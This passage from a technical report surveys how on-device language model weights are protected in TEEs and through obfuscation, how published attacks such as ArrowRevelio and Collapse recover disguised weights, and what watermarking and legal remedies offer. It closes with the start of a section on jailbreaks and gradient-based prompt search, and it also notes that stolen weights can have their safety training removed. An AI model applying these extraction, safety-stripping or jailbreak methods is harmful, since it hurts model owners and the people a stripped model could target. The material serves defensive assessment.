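A language model uses its layers in the same order every time, so the TEE can predict which weights it will need next. While the accelerator works on the first layers, TZ-LLM clears memory for later ones, reads their encrypted weights from flash and decrypts them inside the TEE. After the answer is complete, it releases the memory starting with the last layer, which keeps the protected region contiguous. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay loaded so that the next answer can start sooner.

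TZ-LLM also splits the accelerator's driver in two. The large driver remains on the normal side and schedules all jobs, while a driver of about 1,000 lines in the TEE starts the language model's jobs. Before starting one, the small driver cuts the normal side off from the accelerator, waits for any unfinished job to end, and only then lets the accelerator read protected memory. If it granted access earlier, an attacker's unfinished job could copy the weights out.

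The researchers tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer board with 16 GB of memory. They compared TZ-LLM with unprotected software that also loaded its weights from flash for each request. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took on average 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and the prompts. It then generated text 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly.

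The comparison is less favourable if the unprotected model is already in memory. The overhead on the first token then reached 8.5 times, although it fell to between 13 and 19 per cent with 512-token prompts, because processing them takes long enough to hide most of the loading. Other programs also slowed by up to 6.7 per cent in a test that made TZ-LLM reload its weights repeatedly. These are modest slowdowns for a phone that loads its model only when needed, but they were measured on a development board, not on a phone running on battery.

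AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, which is within the range of model sizes tested. AFM 3 Core Advanced would be much harder to protect with TZ-LLM, which loads every expert of a mixture-of-experts model, including those the current prompt doesn't need, and keeps the weights in memory while the model writes the answer. Apple built Core Advanced to avoid holding every expert in memory. TZ-LLM leaves it to future work to combine its method with loading from flash.

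### Attacks that remain possible against a TEE

TZ-LLM is meant to protect the weights even if an attacker controls Android, every app and the other programs in the TEE. A flaw in the TEE's operating system, the small driver, the software that runs the model or the hardware could still expose them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around the software or hardware isolation that protects on-device models.

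The researchers exclude side channels in general, but describe two that their design may create. Software on the normal side can observe how much memory each group of weights needs and how long each of the model's jobs takes on the accelerator. This may reveal the model's architecture, but not the values of its weights. The researchers knew of no public report of anyone stealing an on-device language model's weights through a side channel.

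They also exclude physical attacks. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly may find the weights unencrypted. This weakness matters more on a phone than in a data centre, because the phone's owner can open the device.

Encrypting the memory would help but might not be enough. In 2025, several research teams defeated memory-encrypting server TEEs from Intel and AMD by fitting inexpensive circuit boards between the processor and its memory modules. The boards would not work directly on most phones, whose memory chips are soldered in place, often on top of the processor. A cloud provider faces such attacks only from people with physical access to its machines.

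### Disguising weights for an unprotected accelerator

Running a language model in a TEE that cannot use an accelerator is very slow. *LoRO* (2025), which describes one kind of partition, reports latency of 112 times the baseline when the model runs entirely in a TEE, compared with 1.49 times for its own method. TZ-LLM's overhead is much lower largely because it brings the accelerator under the TEE's control. Partitioning is for devices where the TEE does not control the accelerator.

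Nearly all of a language model's weights are in layers that each multiply an input matrix *X* by a weight matrix *W*. In a partition, the TEE gives the accelerator a disguised version of *W*. The accelerator multiplies *X* by this version and returns the result, which the TEE converts into *XW*.

The conversion has to take little computation. The TEE could hide *W* very well by adding a random number to every weight, but to remove the effect it would have to multiply *X* by the whole matrix of random numbers, which is as much work as computing *XW*.

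*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that seven published schemes each use one or more of four disguises that take less computation. The table shows the work each disguise leaves for the TEE when the model processes one token and *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns. The full multiplication would take 9 million steps.

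| Disguise | What the accelerator receives | How the TEE recovers *XW* | Work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: Π puts the columns in a secret order | *W*Π | *Y*Π⁻¹ | Moving 3,000 numbers |
| Scaling: *D* multiplies each column by a secret factor | *WD* | *YD*⁻¹ | 3,000 divisions |
| Sparse mask: *S* changes a few of the weights | *W* + *S* | *Y* − *XS* | 90,000 multiplications if *S* changes 1 per cent of the weights |
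| Low-rank mask: *B* (3,000 by *r*) times *A* (*r* by 3,000) changes them all | *W* + *BA* | *Y* − (*XB*)*A* | 12,000 multiplications if *r* is 2 |

The low-rank mask has the same form as a LoRA adapter. It changes every weight, but the TEE can remove it with little computation by multiplying *X* by the two thin matrices in turn.

To see how scaling and permutation work together, suppose *W* has two columns, (1, 3) and (4, 1). The TEE multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 5, which gives (2, 6) and (20, 5), then swaps them. The accelerator receives (20, 5) and (2, 6), but never *W* itself. For the input (1, 1), it adds up the numbers in each column and returns (25, 8). The TEE swaps the results back to (8, 25) and divides by 2 and 5 to get (4, 5), which is correct because 1 + 3 = 4 and 4 + 1 = 5.

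A real scheme also has to hide the values that pass between layers. Someone who saw enough of a layer's true inputs and outputs could work out its weights by solving a set of equations.

### How a public model gives the disguise away

Most developers start with a public language model and fine-tune it on their own data, which usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the developer in the example started from a public model with the columns (1.1, 2.9) and (3.9, 1.2).

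If each column is drawn as an arrow, scaling changes the arrow's length and permutation changes the column's place in the list, but neither changes the arrow's direction. An attacker can therefore compare disguised columns with public ones using the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Disguised column | Cosine with (1.1, 2.9) | Cosine with (3.9, 1.2) |
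|---|---|---|
| (20, 5) | 0.571 | 0.999 |
| (2, 6) | 0.999 | 0.581 |

The correct pairs are obvious, so the attacker knows how the TEE reordered the columns and can compare each column's length with its public partner's. The column (20, 5) is 5.05 times as long and (2, 6) is 2.04 times as long. These ratios are close to the secret factors of 5 and 2, and dividing the columns by them gives (3.96, 0.99) and (0.98, 2.94), which are closer to the private weights than the public model's weights were. A little training on the private model's answers can reduce the remaining errors.

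Matching is easier in a real model because a column may have 768 numbers or more. Unrelated vectors with that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the wrong pairs have cosines near zero.

### Attacks and repairs since 2024

Researchers have repeatedly broken partitions in this way. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that public models could help an attacker defeat several earlier partitions, including some that used additive masks. They proposed TEESlice, which trains a model to concentrate its private knowledge in small pieces that stay in the TEE. This requires changing the model and leaves some of the weights outside the TEE.

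In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison of directions into an attack called ArrowMatch. They assumed the victim had fine-tuned a public model and the attacker could label a small amount of data, less than 1 per cent, by querying the victim's model. They tested the attack on four models, including versions of the text models BERT and GPT-2 and the image classifier ViT. Across seven datasets and five existing schemes, the attacker's copies performed on average 1.67 times as well as copies made with black-box access alone. Attackers with the undisguised weights reached 1.70 times, so the disguises added almost no protection.

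The same researchers proposed a fix called ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions. The TEE mixes the private columns into one secret arrow, *v*, and adds a different multiple of it to each scaled column. In the example, *v* could be the sum of the two private columns, (5, 4). Adding three times *v* to (2, 6) gives (17, 18), and adding *v* once to (20, 5) gives (25, 9). After the swap, the accelerator returns (34, 35) for the input (1, 1). The TEE also needs the product of the input and *v*, which is 9. It subtracts 9 from 34 and three times 9 from 35, leaving 25 and 8, and continues as before to reach (4, 5).

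The ArrowCloak defense reduced the success of the ArrowMatch attack to nearly that of a black-box attack. On a machine with Intel SGX, a TEE for Intel processors, ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. Wang and colleagues argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem on which modern cryptography relies. The problem is to find a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error.

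Some schemes use a different shortcut, saving time in the TEE by preparing one fixed set of secret values in advance and reusing it. In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this weakens the protection.

ArrowCloak itself lasted about a year. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) first showed that the argument from cryptography was wrong. A proof that a scheme is as hard to break as Learning with Errors must show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten weight recovery to resemble the problem. Their matrices also lacked the randomness that the standard problem requires.

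Liu and colleagues also built an attack, ArrowRevelio, because a faulty proof does not mean that a scheme is easy to break. Every disguised column contains some multiple of the same arrow, and the attacker can find the arrow's direction with singular value decomposition, which Carlini and colleagues used to find a model's width. The attacker then removes that direction from the columns and compares what is left with the public model. Removing one direction from a column of 768 numbers leaves 767 directions for the comparison.

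ArrowRevelio matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns in each of six tests, without querying the victim's model. The copies of three classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of inputs, and their accuracy differed from the originals' by at most 1.59 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also tested a stronger mask with many shared directions instead of one. On BERT, with 64 directions, the copy agreed with the original 95.53 per cent of the time. With 512 directions, agreement fell to 48.05 per cent, which is no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. But a mask that large would defeat the purpose of a partition, because removing it takes more computation than running the whole layer inside the TEE. For a square layer 768 wide, removing 512 directions takes about 786,000 multiplications per token, compared with 590,000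 for the whole layer.

### Collapse and its proposed extension

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues went beyond individual schemes. They proved that any efficient combination of the four disguises can be written as

(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π,

where *L* is a low-rank mask. They then attacked this general form with a method called Collapse.

Changing a scheme's secret keys more often can make the weights easier to steal, because each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights. Many schemes change their keys regularly to limit what an attacker can learn about any one disguise, and Collapse exploits this. The attack first works out which columns correspond in at least four copies by testing how many independent directions different groups of columns contain. It then uses the differences between the copies to find the low-rank masks and subtract them. Next, the attacker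 compares the result with a public model to restore the original order, estimate the scaling and locate the weights that the sparse mask changed. Finally, the attacker trains the copy on a set of the victim's answers equal to at most 1 per cent of the original training data.

The researchers tested Collapse on BERT, ViT and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model. In MNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a passage answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a text is positive or negative. CIFAR-100 is a set of images in 100 classes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the attacker's copy. The "black-box" attacker has only the public model and the small training set, and the "white-box" attacker has the undisguised weights.

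| Model and task | Black-box | Collapse against ArrowCloak | White-box | Collapse against the proposed extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.4 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 53.4 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 35.9 |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 63.5 | 90.6 | 90.4 | not reported |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.2 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.4 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.1 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 70.8 |
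| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.6 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.5 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 64.0 |
| Average | 62.5 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 62.2 |

Collapse did about as well against the other schemes tested, including LoRO, and averaged 90.0 per cent against all four disguises together.

The table's last column shows Collapse's results against the researchers' own repair. The TEE now makes each disguised column a mixture of two original columns, so none points in a single private column's direction, and it mixes the rows in the same way. Under this repair, the average accuracy of the copies fell to the black-box level.

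Zhou and colleagues tested the repair only against the original Collapse attack, not a version adapted to the new disguise, and they claim no formal guarantee. ArrowCloak also looked strong against the attack it was designed to stop. Some of the repair's results were worse than the average suggests. On two of the Qwen2.5-0.5B tasks, the attacker did 9 and 16 points better than with black-box access. These gaps may be partly chance, because the accuracy figures come from a single run of each test, but they are a reason to wait for tests against an adapted attack before relying on the repair.

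None of these tests measured how well a stolen model writes text. Most had the model choose a label, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, half as many as AFM 3 Core. Larger models might behave differently, although the attacks rely on matrix properties that do not depend on the task.

### What a partition costs

Zhou and colleagues also timed their schemes on one of BERT's twelve blocks, with an input of 768 tokens. ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds and the proposed extension took 903. The accelerator's arithmetic accounted for only about 6 milliseconds of ArrowCloak's total. The rest was spent disguising data, moving it between the TEE and the accelerator, and recovering the results. All twelve blocks would take about 11 seconds. The prototype was written in Python, and a commercial version would presumably be much faster, but it would still have to make the same transfers for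 every layer.

*TZ-LLM* points out that masking also conflicts with quantization, because adding a mask to 4-bit weights produces numbers that four bits cannot represent. Storing the masked weights at 16 bits instead would quadruple the model's memory use and cut a phone's maximum speed from, for example, 40 tokens a second to 10. A scheme called TSQP avoids this through special training, but it is one of the schemes that Collapse broke.

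### Amulet's different design

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) describes a design that avoids most of the trips between the TEE and the accelerator. The TEE disguises the entire model in advance, and the accelerator then runs it from start to finish. The TEE takes part only twice per inference, to disguise the input and to restore the output.

Amulet multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by matrices of random numbers. For layer *i*, the accelerator receives

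*Q*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹ *W*ᵢ *Q*ᵢ.

Every disguised weight is now a mixture of all the weights in the matrix, so no private columns remain to compare with a public model. Each layer's output carries the disguise *Q*ᵢ, which the next layer's matrix cancels as it applies its own. Disguising the weights would take too much computation for the TEE to repeat during each request, but it has to do this only once.

The steps between the matrix multiplications are harder to protect because they apply functions to each number separately, for example replacing negative numbers with zero, and these functions give wrong answers if the numbers are mixed together. For these steps, Amulet changes the disguise to a secret reordering that hides the true values among many others in a larger matrix. It then applies the function and changes the disguise back.

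On a laptop with Intel SGX and an NVIDIA graphics processor, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model and was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. Its answers matched the original models' in every test. The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters. The disguised models take up more space, by 32 per cent for a small image model and 204 per cent for a larger one.

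The TEE must also prepare fresh random numbers for each inference. This took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, though the device can do it while idle. A language model runs once for every token it generates, so if each run counts as an inference, a 200-token answer would need more than two minutes of preparation. The researchers tested their language models on text classification, which takes a single run.

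Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The proof treats each layer separately and assumes that the random matrices are independent. They then argue that combining the layers leaks nothing more. But in a language model, Amulet has to use the same random matrix for the input and output of each attention block. ArrowCloak failed because its columns shared a secret, so outside researchers should check whether reusing the matrix weakens Amulet. Zhou and colleagues did not include Amulet in their tests.

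Wang, Guan and colleagues proposed another compromise, *SLIM*, in 2026. They describe existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

### Whether the attacker has a public base model

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio both require the public model the developer started from. Collapse requires it only for the last stage, but without that model the attacker would be left with columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales.

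These attacks apply to any app that ships a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4. They may also apply to Gemini Nano 4, which Google built on Gemma 4. If Google fine-tuned the public weights, many columns would probably still point in nearly the same directions as Gemma 4's, but they would not if it trained the two models separately, even with identical architectures. Without details from Google, a cautious assessor should assume that the attacks would work.

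Apple's AFM 3 models have no known public counterpart with similar weights. They were reportedly distilled from Gemini, but distillation trains a model to give similar answers without giving it similar weights. Apple's earlier on-device model, which developers could download with the adapter toolkit, is a possible substitute, but it would help only if Apple had trained AFM 3 Core from its weights. That seems doubtful because the AFM 3 family was custom-built with Google.

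A company can later lose this advantage if an attacker extracts one version of its model and the company fine-tunes that version to make the next one. The attacker can then use the stolen version as the base model for an attack on the new one.

### What phones and laptops have today

Data centres have better hardware for this purpose. Recent NVIDIA server processors, the Hopper and Blackwell generations, can extend a TEE to the accelerator, so a cloud provider can protect weights in use without disguising them. Many consumer devices do not yet have comparable protection. SGX, which researchers used to test several of the partitions, is also a poor basis for new laptop products because Intel dropped it from its consumer processors with the eleventh generation.

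Phones have secure hardware, but its best-documented uses are much smaller jobs than running a language model. Apple's chips contain the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects encryption keys and handles face and fingerprint data. For Face ID, it can use the chip's neural accelerator in a protected mode, and the hardware resets the accelerator's state at each switch into or out of that mode. An iPhone can therefore already share an accelerator between secure and ordinary tasks. Android phones commonly use TrustZone to protect keys and match fingerprints.

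A phone can have a secure processor and still run its language model elsewhere. Gemini Nano runs through AICore, an Android system service, which suggests that its weights depend on the operating system's ordinary protections. An assessor should count a trusted execution environment (TEE) as protection for Gemini Nano or AFM 3 only if the vendor states that, while the model runs, the weights stay inside the TEE or are obfuscated whenever they leave it.

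## Estimating the cost of a leak and preparing for one

No protection available on phones today guarantees that a model's weights will stay secret, and most protections slow the model down, use more memory or take engineering time. Before adopting one, a developer needs to estimate how much a leak would cost and how much of that loss the protection would prevent. The original training bill is a poor guide to the loss, because the owner keeps the weights after a leak and loses only the advantage of being the only one who has them.

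### What a thief gains

Stealing a model's weights saves a thief no more than the cost of the cheapest equally good alternative. If fine-tuning a free model for $20,000 gives equally good results, the theft saves about $20,000, even if the owner spent $2 million training the stolen model.

Stolen weights also save a competitor time. In June 2020, the Chinese video app Douyin introduced an effect that redraws users' faces in the style of a comic. A competitor, Yiruike, released a very similar effect seven weeks later. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, and the courts concluded that Yiruike had very probably used the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. This would have let Yiruike skip the work of drawing training examples and training a model on them.

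The files can also teach a rival how the owner builds models, for instance how AFM 3 Core Advanced chooses its experts.

Finally, a thief can remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance with harmful requests. A cloud provider's customers can fine-tune a model only if the provider offers that service, and the provider can screen their training data. For a small model, the thief's gain is modest because anyone can do the same to a model that is free to download.

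### What makes stolen weights less valuable

Gemma 4, which Google calls the base model for Gemini Nano 4, is a close substitute for it. Chou and Chang (2026) told developers in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that code written for Gemma 4 would work automatically on phones with Nano 4. Someone who stole Nano 4 would gain only Google's further optimisations and any other changes it made, which may not be much.

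A thief who wanted a specialised model might also find one for free. The Next Web (2026) reported that by April 2026 developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants.

Models also become outdated quickly. The Pixel 9, 10 and 11 each brought a new generation of Gemini Nano, so a generation stays current for about a year. A rival gains less from a leaked model if its owner has already replaced it.

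Some weights are useless on their own. Apple says an adapter for its version 26 model takes up only about 160 MB, but a thief would also need the matching base model to use it. A model in an unusual format may need the vendor's software to run, although a skilled thief could convert it.

### Whether small models are worth protecting

Google gave Gemma 4 away, so it evidently thought the benefits of publishing models of this size outweighed the loss of secrecy. A developer could reasonably leave similar models unprotected. Rivals that can train language models already have better ones, and everyone else can download Gemma. Protection fails if anyone extracts the model from a single phone, and it does not prevent distillation. It may also make every customer wait longer for answers. The developer might do better to spend the money on the next model.

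This argument depends on a free substitute, and none is known for Apple's AFM 3 models. Apple designed AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters, to run on a phone with 12 GB of memory. A rival could not get the same result just by downloading a large open model. Size alone does not make a model valuable, since the Gemma 4 family includes larger models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

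The argument is also weaker for filters, because leaking them can harm other people, and for adapters, which may contain the results of years of private work not available in any public model.

It therefore makes sense to assess each component separately. A base model close to Gemma 4 probably needs little protection, while an adapter trained on expensive private examples may need more.

### A worked estimate for an adapter

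Suppose a company has trained an adapter to write customer letters and ships it in its own app, along with an open base model. Protection reduces the chance of a leak during the adapter's useful life from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and a leak would cost the company *D*. The expected saving is then

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D*.

Apple advises developers to use 100 to 1,000 examples to teach an adapter a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. The estimate below uses 5,000. The prices and probabilities are assumptions, and anyone assessing a real adapter should replace them.

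| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 example letters at $10 each | $50,000 | Apple's advice on quantity; assumed price |
| Training and testing | $30,000 | Assumed |
| Replacement cost | $80,000 | Sum of the two |
| Useful life | 12 months | Roughly the time between generations of Gemini Nano |
| Value left if the leak comes after three months | $60,000 | Nine-twelfths of the replacement cost |
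| Company's loss if a rival uses the adapter | $30,000 | Assumed to be half the remaining value |
| Chance of a leak without and with protection | 40% and 10% | Assumed |
| Expected saving | $9,000 | 0.3 × $30,000 |

Even this estimate may be too high, because a rival who cannot extract the adapter may copy its behaviour through queries. A warm device can generate 5,600 answers a day, as calculated earlier, so one laptop could produce 5,000 training examples in less than a day. If an imitation would cost the company $20,000, protecting the weights prevents only the remaining $10,000 of the loss, and the expected saving falls to $3,000.

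TZ-LLM's protection reportedly slows the first token by 5.2 to 28.3 per cent and the rest of the answer by 1.3 to 4.9 per cent. On a phone that takes one second to process a prompt and writes 200 tokens at 30 a second, an answer would take 0.14 to 0.61 seconds longer, or about 2 to 8 per cent. If the phone draws the same power throughout, each answer also uses 2 to 8 per cent more energy. A customer who asked for ten letters a day would wait an extra 8 to 37 minutes a year. For 10,000 such customers, the total would be 1,400 to 6,200 hours, which seems a lot of waiting to prevent an expected loss of $3,000 to $9,000.

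An app developer could not install TZ-LLM, because it requires changes to the phone's secure software. Ordinary encryption is the realistic choice, and it adds little delay once the model has loaded. Encryption that took $2,000 of an engineer's time and reduced the chance of a leak from 40 to 30 per cent would save $3,000 if the thief had no other way to copy the adapter, but only $1,000 if the thief would turn to querying the model instead.

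The result depends heavily on the price of the examples. If lawyers or doctors had to write them at $100 each, the replacement cost would be $530,000 and the expected saving from the stronger protection would be almost $60,000, before accounting for copying through queries. In that case the company should consider keeping the feature on a server, where it can also limit queries.

### Proving where a copy came from

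After a leak, the owner may need to show that someone else's model is a copy. This is easy if the thief posts the original file. The owner can compute the posted file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the released version.

If the thief has converted or fine-tuned the model, the owner can compare the directions of the columns in its weight matrices with the original's, as the attacks on disguised weights do. These directions are a fingerprint, a feature the owner can measure without having changed the model before release. The Beijing court in the Douyin case relied on a similar comparison. It considered whether Yiruike probably had access to Douyin's model and how closely the architectures and parameters matched. It also considered whether Yiruike had developed its model independently, but Yiruike could not provide enough evidence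 that it had.

Fingerprints are harder to interpret when the owner's model and the suspect model are both based on the same public model. If two unrelated developers fine-tune Gemma 4, their models will have very similar weights, so an owner must show that the suspect model also matches the changes they made to Gemma.

A thief may run the model on a server or encrypt it, which leaves the owner with only black-box access. The owner then needs a fingerprint based on unusual answers, or a watermark, which is a secret mark added to the model before release. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an app store watermark models in apps that developers have already submitted. The tool makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret pattern, such as a small square in a corner.

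The tool does this by changing one layer, usually the last. For a batch of marked images, let *X* be the layer's inputs, *W* its weights, *b* a fixed offset and *T* the scores it gives to each possible answer, so that

*T* = *XW* + *b*.

Suppose a marked picture of a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "keep left". The tool swaps the two scores to get the desired scores *T*′, then calculates new weights

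*W*′ = *X*⁺(*T*′ − *b*),

where *X*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *X*, a standard substitute for division that gives the best-fitting answer when no exact one exists. The tool needs to run the model only forwards, without any training.

To check a suspect app, the app store sends it marked images and counts how often it gives the chosen wrong answer. The researchers compared 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones and set the threshold at 40 per cent. Assuming a clean model gives the chosen answer to 10 per cent of marked images and its answers are independent, its chance of reaching 40 out of 100 is less than one in a trillion. But the answers are not independent, because every image carries the same pattern, so the owner should also test clean models of the same type.

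The watermark worked on at least 80 per cent of marked images in every test with the researchers' own algorithm. When the researchers had the original type of training data, the models' ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Without it, accuracy fell by up to 12.76 points, which few developers would accept. The tool successfully marked 327 of 403 Android apps. Nearly all the tests involved images. Two small text classifiers also recognised more than 85 per cent of marked samples, but no test involved a model that writes text.

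### How well a mark survives

*THEMIS* tested its watermark against thieves who train a new model on the marked model's answers, and found that enough of it survived to identify the copy. It did not test fine-tuning or pruning (removing weights that contribute little to the output), reasoning that neither works on an on-device model because the format does not allow changes or training. This is not convincing, since the paper's own tool begins by rebuilding the model in a form that allows changes. The survey by Huang and colleagues, which has the same lead author as *THEMIS*, also describes REOM, a tool that converts on-device models into trainable ones.

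*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures for fine-tuning a language model, although its main aim is to let phone makers stop resellers from running unauthorised models on their hardware. To mark a model, the researchers give each layer a secret string of bits and train the layer so that its output on secret inputs, multiplied by a secret matrix, reproduces those bits. A penalty for large changes to the weights keeps the model's ordinary answers nearly the same. When they marked a model only before quantization, rounding damaged about 3 per cent of the bits, so they adjust the mark again afterwards.

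On the phone, software in the TEE checks a few random layers after every 100 tokens and stops the model if any bit is wrong. In tests on models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, this added 8 to 9 per cent to the time for each token and about 7 per cent to the energy. If a reseller had replaced four of a model's 36 layers, a single check of four layers would miss the change 61 per cent of the time, but ten checks in a row would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. The checks don't keep the weights secret, because the weights stay in ordinary memory.

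The same mark could serve as evidence of ownership if the owner can read the suspect model's weights. An untouched copy of Llama 3 8B, stored at 8 bits per weight, matched every bit. After the researchers fine-tuned all its layers, 84.84 per cent matched, compared with 67.71 per cent for a version that never had the mark. The gap is clear, but an unmarked Qwen3 8B model matched 81.33 per cent of its own test bits. An owner therefore needs to compare a suspect with unmarked versions of the same model, because a single threshold for all models could lead to a false accusation. More fine-tuning might reduce the match further.

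*AttestLLM* does not test pruning either. Pruning could plausibly damage a mark more than fine-tuning does, because the mark may depend on weights that ordinary inputs rarely use, and pruning tends to remove those first.

A thief may be able to hide the mark without altering it. Huang and colleagues warn that converting the model to another format, encrypting it or filtering its inputs and outputs can disrupt the answers an owner looks for. For example, an app could refuse strange prompts or rewrite every answer before showing it. The model would remain useful to customers, but the owner would no longer see the response that identifies it.

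A mark shared by every phone also cannot show who leaked the model. To trace a leak, the maker would have to give each phone slightly different weights, and two attackers could compare their copies to see where the weights differ. A cloud provider can much more easily limit how many employees have access and give each one a separately marked copy.

### Trade secrets and the right to take products apart

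In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The law prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. Its definition of improper means expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is taking a product apart to learn how it works.

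The European Union's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, is similar. It allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on the market. They may do the same with a product they lawfully possess if they have no valid legal duty to refrain from acquiring the secret.

These rules could help someone who extracts weights from a phone they bought, but not someone who breaks into a data centre, because the intruder has no lawful access to the machine. The phone's licence may prohibit reverse engineering, but it is unclear whether this would defeat the defence. No US or EU court appears to have decided whether extracting a language model's weights from one's own device violates trade secret law.

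Encryption can strengthen the developer's legal position even if it only delays an attacker, because a company that ships readable weights to millions of customers will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Once a copy is public, the company may still have a claim against the person who leaked it, but it has little chance of making the weights secret again.

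### Copyright, technical locks and licences

Copyright protects original human expression, but a training program sets a model's weights automatically. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights are therefore largely ineligible for copyright. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, likewise describes them as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions". A developer could reply that people choose the architecture, training data and training method, and that these choices shape the weights. Courts in the United States and the EU do not seem to have settled the question. Copyright clearly covers the human-written software that runs the model.

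The EU also has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to compile. It covers collections of independent items that people can access individually. Model weights fit this definition poorly because a single weight means little without the rest.

The uncertainty about whether copyright covers weights also affects the rules against breaking technical locks. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, with exceptions that include some security testing and reverse engineering to make programs work together. The EU's 2001 copyright directive also ties its protection of technical locks to copyright and related rights. If copyright does not cover weights, a lock that guards only weights may fall outside these rules, though a company might argue that the same lock also protects its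 software. Here too, no court appears to have ruled on a language model's weights.

Licence terms are another route, but they bind only people who have agreed to them. A developer who accepted Apple's terms for its adapter toolkit would breach them by publishing the base model, but a stranger who later downloaded the file would have no contract with Apple. Henderson and Lemley found that model makers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had never sought damages or a court order. They also argue against enforcing many of these terms, which they say discourage honest research, restrict competition and create something close to copyright where none should exist. They acknowledge that this would leave model makers with fewer tools against harmful misuse, and would prefer legislators to decide which uses to prohibit.

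China has gone further. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reported that the court upheld the judgment for Douyin on 31 March 2025. The court treated the model's architecture and parameters as a competitive interest under unfair competition law, but not under copyright law. That September, the Supreme People's Court listed the case as an example for other courts. The decision concerned an image model that a direct competitor had put into its own product, so it may not help much against a hobbyist who posts weights without selling anything.

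### Planning for a leak

The developer has to do much of the useful preparation before release. It should keep dated training records and the hash of every released file, which will help prove what it made and when. If it adds a watermark, it should prepare several secret triggers and use them sparingly, because a thief who learns a trigger can block it, and the developer may have to reveal one to prove its case. The developer should also be able to replace the model quickly. It should keep anything too sensitive to publish, such as access keys or customer records, out of the files and the training data.

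After a leak, the developer needs to find out which version leaked and whether it includes adapters or filters. It should save a copy of the leaked file and a record of where it appeared before asking the website to remove it. A formal takedown notice under US copyright law requires the sender to state that it acts for the copyright owner, which is a risky claim for weights alone. A request based on the website's own rules may be safer.

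Removal may slow the spread, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The developer should find out how the attacker got the weights and fix that weakness before shipping a replacement, or the new model may leak the same way. The developer should replace leaked filters first, because attackers can use them against customers immediately. If the leaked model is close to a public one and includes nothing private, the developer may reasonably do little more than record the leak and continue with the next version.

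## Testing the model against hostile inputs and tampering

An attacker can make a model misbehave without copying it. One way is prompt injection, described earlier. Another is a *jailbreak*, in which the user words a request so that the model produces material its maker trained it to refuse. Injection mostly harms the user, while a jailbreak mostly harms other people, such as someone who receives a threatening letter the model wrote. An attacker who can alter the model's files may be able to make it misbehave without using either method.

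### Searching with and without the weights

Both attacks depend on finding the right words. Suppose the attacker wants some text *x* to make the model give the reply *y*, such as agreeing to forward an e-mail. The distance still to go is the loss, the same kind of penalty that distillation reduces:

−log *P*(*y* | *x*).

With white-box access, the attacker can calculate the loss exactly. They can also calculate its gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the input. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so if the attacker replaces a token *a* with a token *b*, the loss changes by roughly

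*g* · (*b* − *a*),

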